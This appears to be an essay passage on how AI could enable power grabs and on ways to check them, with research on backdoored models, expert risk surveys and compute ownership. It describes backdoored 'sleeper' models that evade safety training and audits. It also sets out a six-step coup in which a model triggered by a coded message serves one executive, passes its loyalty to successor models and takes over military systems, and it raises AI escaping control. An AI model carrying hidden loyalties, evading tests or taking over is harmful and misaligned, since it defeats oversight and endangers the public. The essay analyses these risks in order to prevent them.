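People who build AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. The system would work normally for its customers, pass their security tests and later act for its secret master. Experiments with language models suggest this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent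 in the largest models.

Auditors have had some success in finding hidden aims in AI models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. An army that buys AI as a service might be in a similar position to the fourth team.

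The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. A few executives or officials could use a model that nobody else had, and gain influence until they were strong enough to take over. AI companies already run models internally that outsiders can't use, including the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. That model could have been useful to somebody in charge without being secretly loyal to them, and few people outside the company could have matched its outputs.

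No existing system could run an army or a government, so all of this concerns future AI. The three mechanisms depend on different abilities. Replacing an army requires robots as well as good software, while a company could exploit exclusive access with software alone.

### A coup in six steps

Here is one way a hidden loyalty might lead to a coup. The mechanism comes from Davidson and his co-authors, and the details are invented.

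1. AI agents do most of the research at a leading AI company. Its chief executive can now start a large training run with two colleagues instead of two hundred.
2. He has the agents train the company's next model to serve him when it receives a coded message. Otherwise it behaves normally.
3. The model passes the company's tests and the army's, because none of them contains the message. It then helps to train its successor and passes on the loyalty.
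4. The government fears that a rival country will automate its forces first. It installs the successor in drones, armoured vehicles and military communications.
5. During a disputed election, the chief executive sends the message. A few automated units occupy the parliament and the main broadcasters, and the communications system delays orders to all the others.
6. Officers who want to resist can't find out how many of their colleagues would join them. By the time they can, the new government controls the capital.

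The army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The scenario still requires a lot of luck. Two colleagues have to keep quiet for perhaps several years, retraining must not erase the loyalty, and the army has to give one supplier's model control of both weapons and communications.

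Several of the countermeasures that Davidson and his co-authors propose would break this chain:

| What the plot needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| A secret training run | Records of how models are trained, and no single person with the power to change them |
| A loyalty that tests miss | Outside auditors with access to the weights and training data |
| AI agents that help with the plot | Rules, built in by training, that make them refuse |
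| One model throughout the army | Several independent suppliers, none with enough force to overpower the rest |
| Capabilities nobody else has | Access to the best models for several companies and branches of government |

Using several suppliers should protect better against secret loyalties than against ordinary faults. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why they would all be secretly loyal to the same person. They could be if one company trained its model on another's outputs, or if the suppliers all rent the same model.

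Wider access is also risky, because a system that helps a parliament check the executive might also help somebody attack a hospital. Davidson and his co-authors mainly want access for institutions that can check one another, which is a narrower proposal than letting everyone download the weights.

The demand that AI should refuse to assist a coup is also hard to reconcile with the instrument view, since a perfect instrument would help. To be safe under a bad ruler, a system needs rules that the ruler can't cancel, and it then has something like a commitment of its own. Chai and Railton's point about children who resist harmful requests applies here. But a system that can refuse its owner might refuse for bad reasons, and people would have more trouble correcting it. One compromise is to let the system decline an order but forbid it to resist shutdown or take other action against the person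 who gave the order. A coup that depended on the system's work would then fail without the system having to seize anything.

A plotter who replaces human helpers with AI systems must trust those systems with weapons, communications and secrets, and he has removed many of the people who could have checked them. If he has misjudged the systems' goals, he may have made it much easier for them to take over. A human's attempt to seize power through AI can therefore lead to AI that nobody controls, so the two dangers are not strict alternatives.

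### Capability without power

All three mechanisms assume that capable AI turns into power fairly quickly. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both changed the world. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A model may plan a campaign better than any general, but it commands no troops until people give it control of them. On this view, societies can let AI become more capable and still be careful about how much power they give it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and describe superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

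In arguing that change will be slow, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, a language model is the invention and a code editor that uses it is a product. Early adopters make simple apps with the editor, and people adapt their habits and organisations to what it can do only later. He thinks there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

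Electricity is the standard precedent for slow adoption. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, widespread use lags technical ability by decades in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions and regulators limit the speed of adoption.

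Armies are a field of that kind, so this is a serious objection to the six steps above. Generals have good reasons to distrust software that might fire on their own side, but fear of a rival can overcome that caution, and a ruler who wants an obedient force may care less about how well it fights foreign armies. The argument from slow diffusion is weakest when access is exclusive, because a company that uses a model for its own research or hacking doesn't need customers, a regulator's approval or a change in anybody else's habits. The time between invention and use could be days.

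Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended their position in several essays. *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) states in its subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In November 2025 they published a statement of common ground with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI should not control critical systems, that a secret runaway acceleration of AI research inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for this. So even people who expect AI to spread slowly accept that what happens inside a laboratory may need separate attention.

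Narayanan and Kapoor warn against restricting AI to a few trusted developers, as policymakers will want to do if they see it as something like a nuclear weapon. They argue that such a restriction would create the concentration of power that people ought to fear, and would make society more fragile because so many people would depend on the same few suppliers. They would put more effort into resilience, for example by helping banks, hospitals and software companies defend themselves with the same technology that attackers use.

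Resilience is a good policy for harms that many small attackers can cause and that defenders can survive. It helps less against a weapon with no adequate defence, where one successful attack is enough. Restricting AI to a few developers is therefore hard to judge in general. It reduces the number of people who could misuse a capability but gives each of those who remain much more power.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

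James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities scholar at University College Cork, takes the criticism of AI developers further in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025). He argues that predictions of an almighty machine serve the people building it. If superintelligence is inevitable, the public can only hope that the right experts build it first, and the companies present themselves as those experts. Surveillance, poor working conditions and data ownership then look like minor problems. O'Sullivan sees them as political questions about who governs existing systems, which people could decide differently.

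This fairly describes how some companies benefit. A developer that warns of catastrophe also advertises the power of its product, and strict licensing might keep smaller competitors out. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Some of the people who give this warning have nothing to sell, and many of them want the companies to stop. The opposite claim can be just as convenient, because if AI is only a tool, a company can blame whoever used it.

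O'Sullivan and Davidson's group disagree about the likely future of AI but worry about some of the same people. Outside audits, limits on executive control and competition between suppliers would be worth having even if AI never became much more capable than it is now, because a company that supplies most of a government's software already has considerable influence over that government.

### What 272 experts estimated

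In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including "power centralization" and AI pursuing its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

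Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, damage of more than $100 billion, or harms such as "authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no further safeguards, and again assuming that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts.

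| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No further safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

The figure of 17 per cent follows from the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. Their main table gives intervals only for the five most severe risks, which include power centralisation but not AI pursuing its own goals. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recalculates the average many times with randomly redrawn sets of respondents. They show how much the average depends on who happened to answer, but not whether the experts as a group are too worried or not worried enough.

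The two risks seem to have worried the experts about equally. A one-point difference is too small to rank one above the other, especially as the two groups of respondents only partly overlapped. Safeguards reduced the estimate for power centralisation by about two-fifths, compared with nearly three-fifths for competitive races between developers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, quotes an expert who called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

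The 18 per cent covers more than the risk of a coup, because the definition the experts saw includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. Some of them were thinking of business. One explained a high rating by saying that large companies could use their control of computing power to drive new laboratories out of the market. Another imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance. Since a loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, an expert could give a high number without expecting anyone to seize a country.

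The experts on AI pursuing its own goals did not all accept that premise either. One said harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model", which is close to the view that AI is only an instrument. Others pointed to deception that researchers had already demonstrated in models.

Earlier research suggests that both estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some participants also nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. But the last round ended eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect it.

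When all the experts could choose three risks from the full list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent. The panel's two most common concerns both involve people using AI against other people, so both are compatible with the instrument view.

### Who owns the computing power

A small group can monopolise advanced AI only if others can't build their own. The best evidence on whether others can concerns the computers needed to train and run large models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the total performance in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the share belonging to governments and universities shrank. About 75 per cent of the performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

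The largest system in Pilz and colleagues' data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. They estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion, which few universities or small countries could afford. Their data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, so any shares calculated from them are approximate. The trend is still clear enough, since the cost of the leading system was roughly doubling every year.

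Access can be unequal even among those who can pay. One participant in the Delphi study reported that an AI start-up had struggled to rent dedicated chips because the main cloud companies favoured their large existing customers. Cloud companies that also develop AI have a further reason to put their own needs first.

The supply of chips depends on even fewer firms. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Governments can use these bottlenecks to find out who is building very large computers, which might expose a secret project. They can also decide who gets the chips, as the United States has done with its export controls on China.

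Owning the hardware is different from controlling what runs on it. A cloud company may rent most of its chips to a developer and have no access to the developer's weights. But it can usually cut the developer off, so there is one more party who could refuse to cooperate. If the same person owned the chips, the weights and the company that trained them, this check would disappear.

### Would a single project be safer?

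Some people want governments to concentrate development further by merging the leading efforts into one national or international project. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others want a single project because they think it could take the time to be careful.

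In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson compared one project with several on racing, security and power. They found that even the direction of some effects was uncertain.

The main attraction of merging AI companies into one project is that it could reduce the pressure to race. Hypothetically, three American companies might be two months apart, with the nearest Chinese developer a year behind. A company that stopped for three months to fix a safety problem would lose its lead to a domestic rival, while a merged project could stop for as long and still be nine months ahead. But the merger might also alarm the Chinese government into speeding up its own work, which could shrink that lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that rivals might sabotage a project that seemed likely to give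 one country dominance.

A government could protect a single project as closely as its military secrets, and would have fewer buildings and employees to guard. But the project would attract the best foreign spies as soon as it started, and a successful thief would get everything at once instead of one company's work, as happens today.

A merger's effect on power is easier to predict. With several developers, an employee who objects to an order can join a competitor, customers can leave, and one company can use its model to examine another's. A merger removes most of these checks and makes all three routes to a coup easier. A government project might add checks that private companies lack, such as courts and parliamentary oversight, but these are least reliable when the head of government wants to abuse the project.

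Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought that how well projects are run mattered more than how many there are. Strong security, outside oversight and limits on what leaders can order would help whether or not projects are merged, so governments could start on them before making that decision.

An international project would spread control more widely, at least on paper. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill examine Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held a majority of the votes at first, which made it willing to join, and its share fell as more countries became members. A similar body for AI could require several governments to approve each new use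 of a model. However, a very capable AI system might help a member leave the organisation and dominate the others, whereas a satellite network was little help for that. The country that hosted the data centres could seize them before the others had time to vote.
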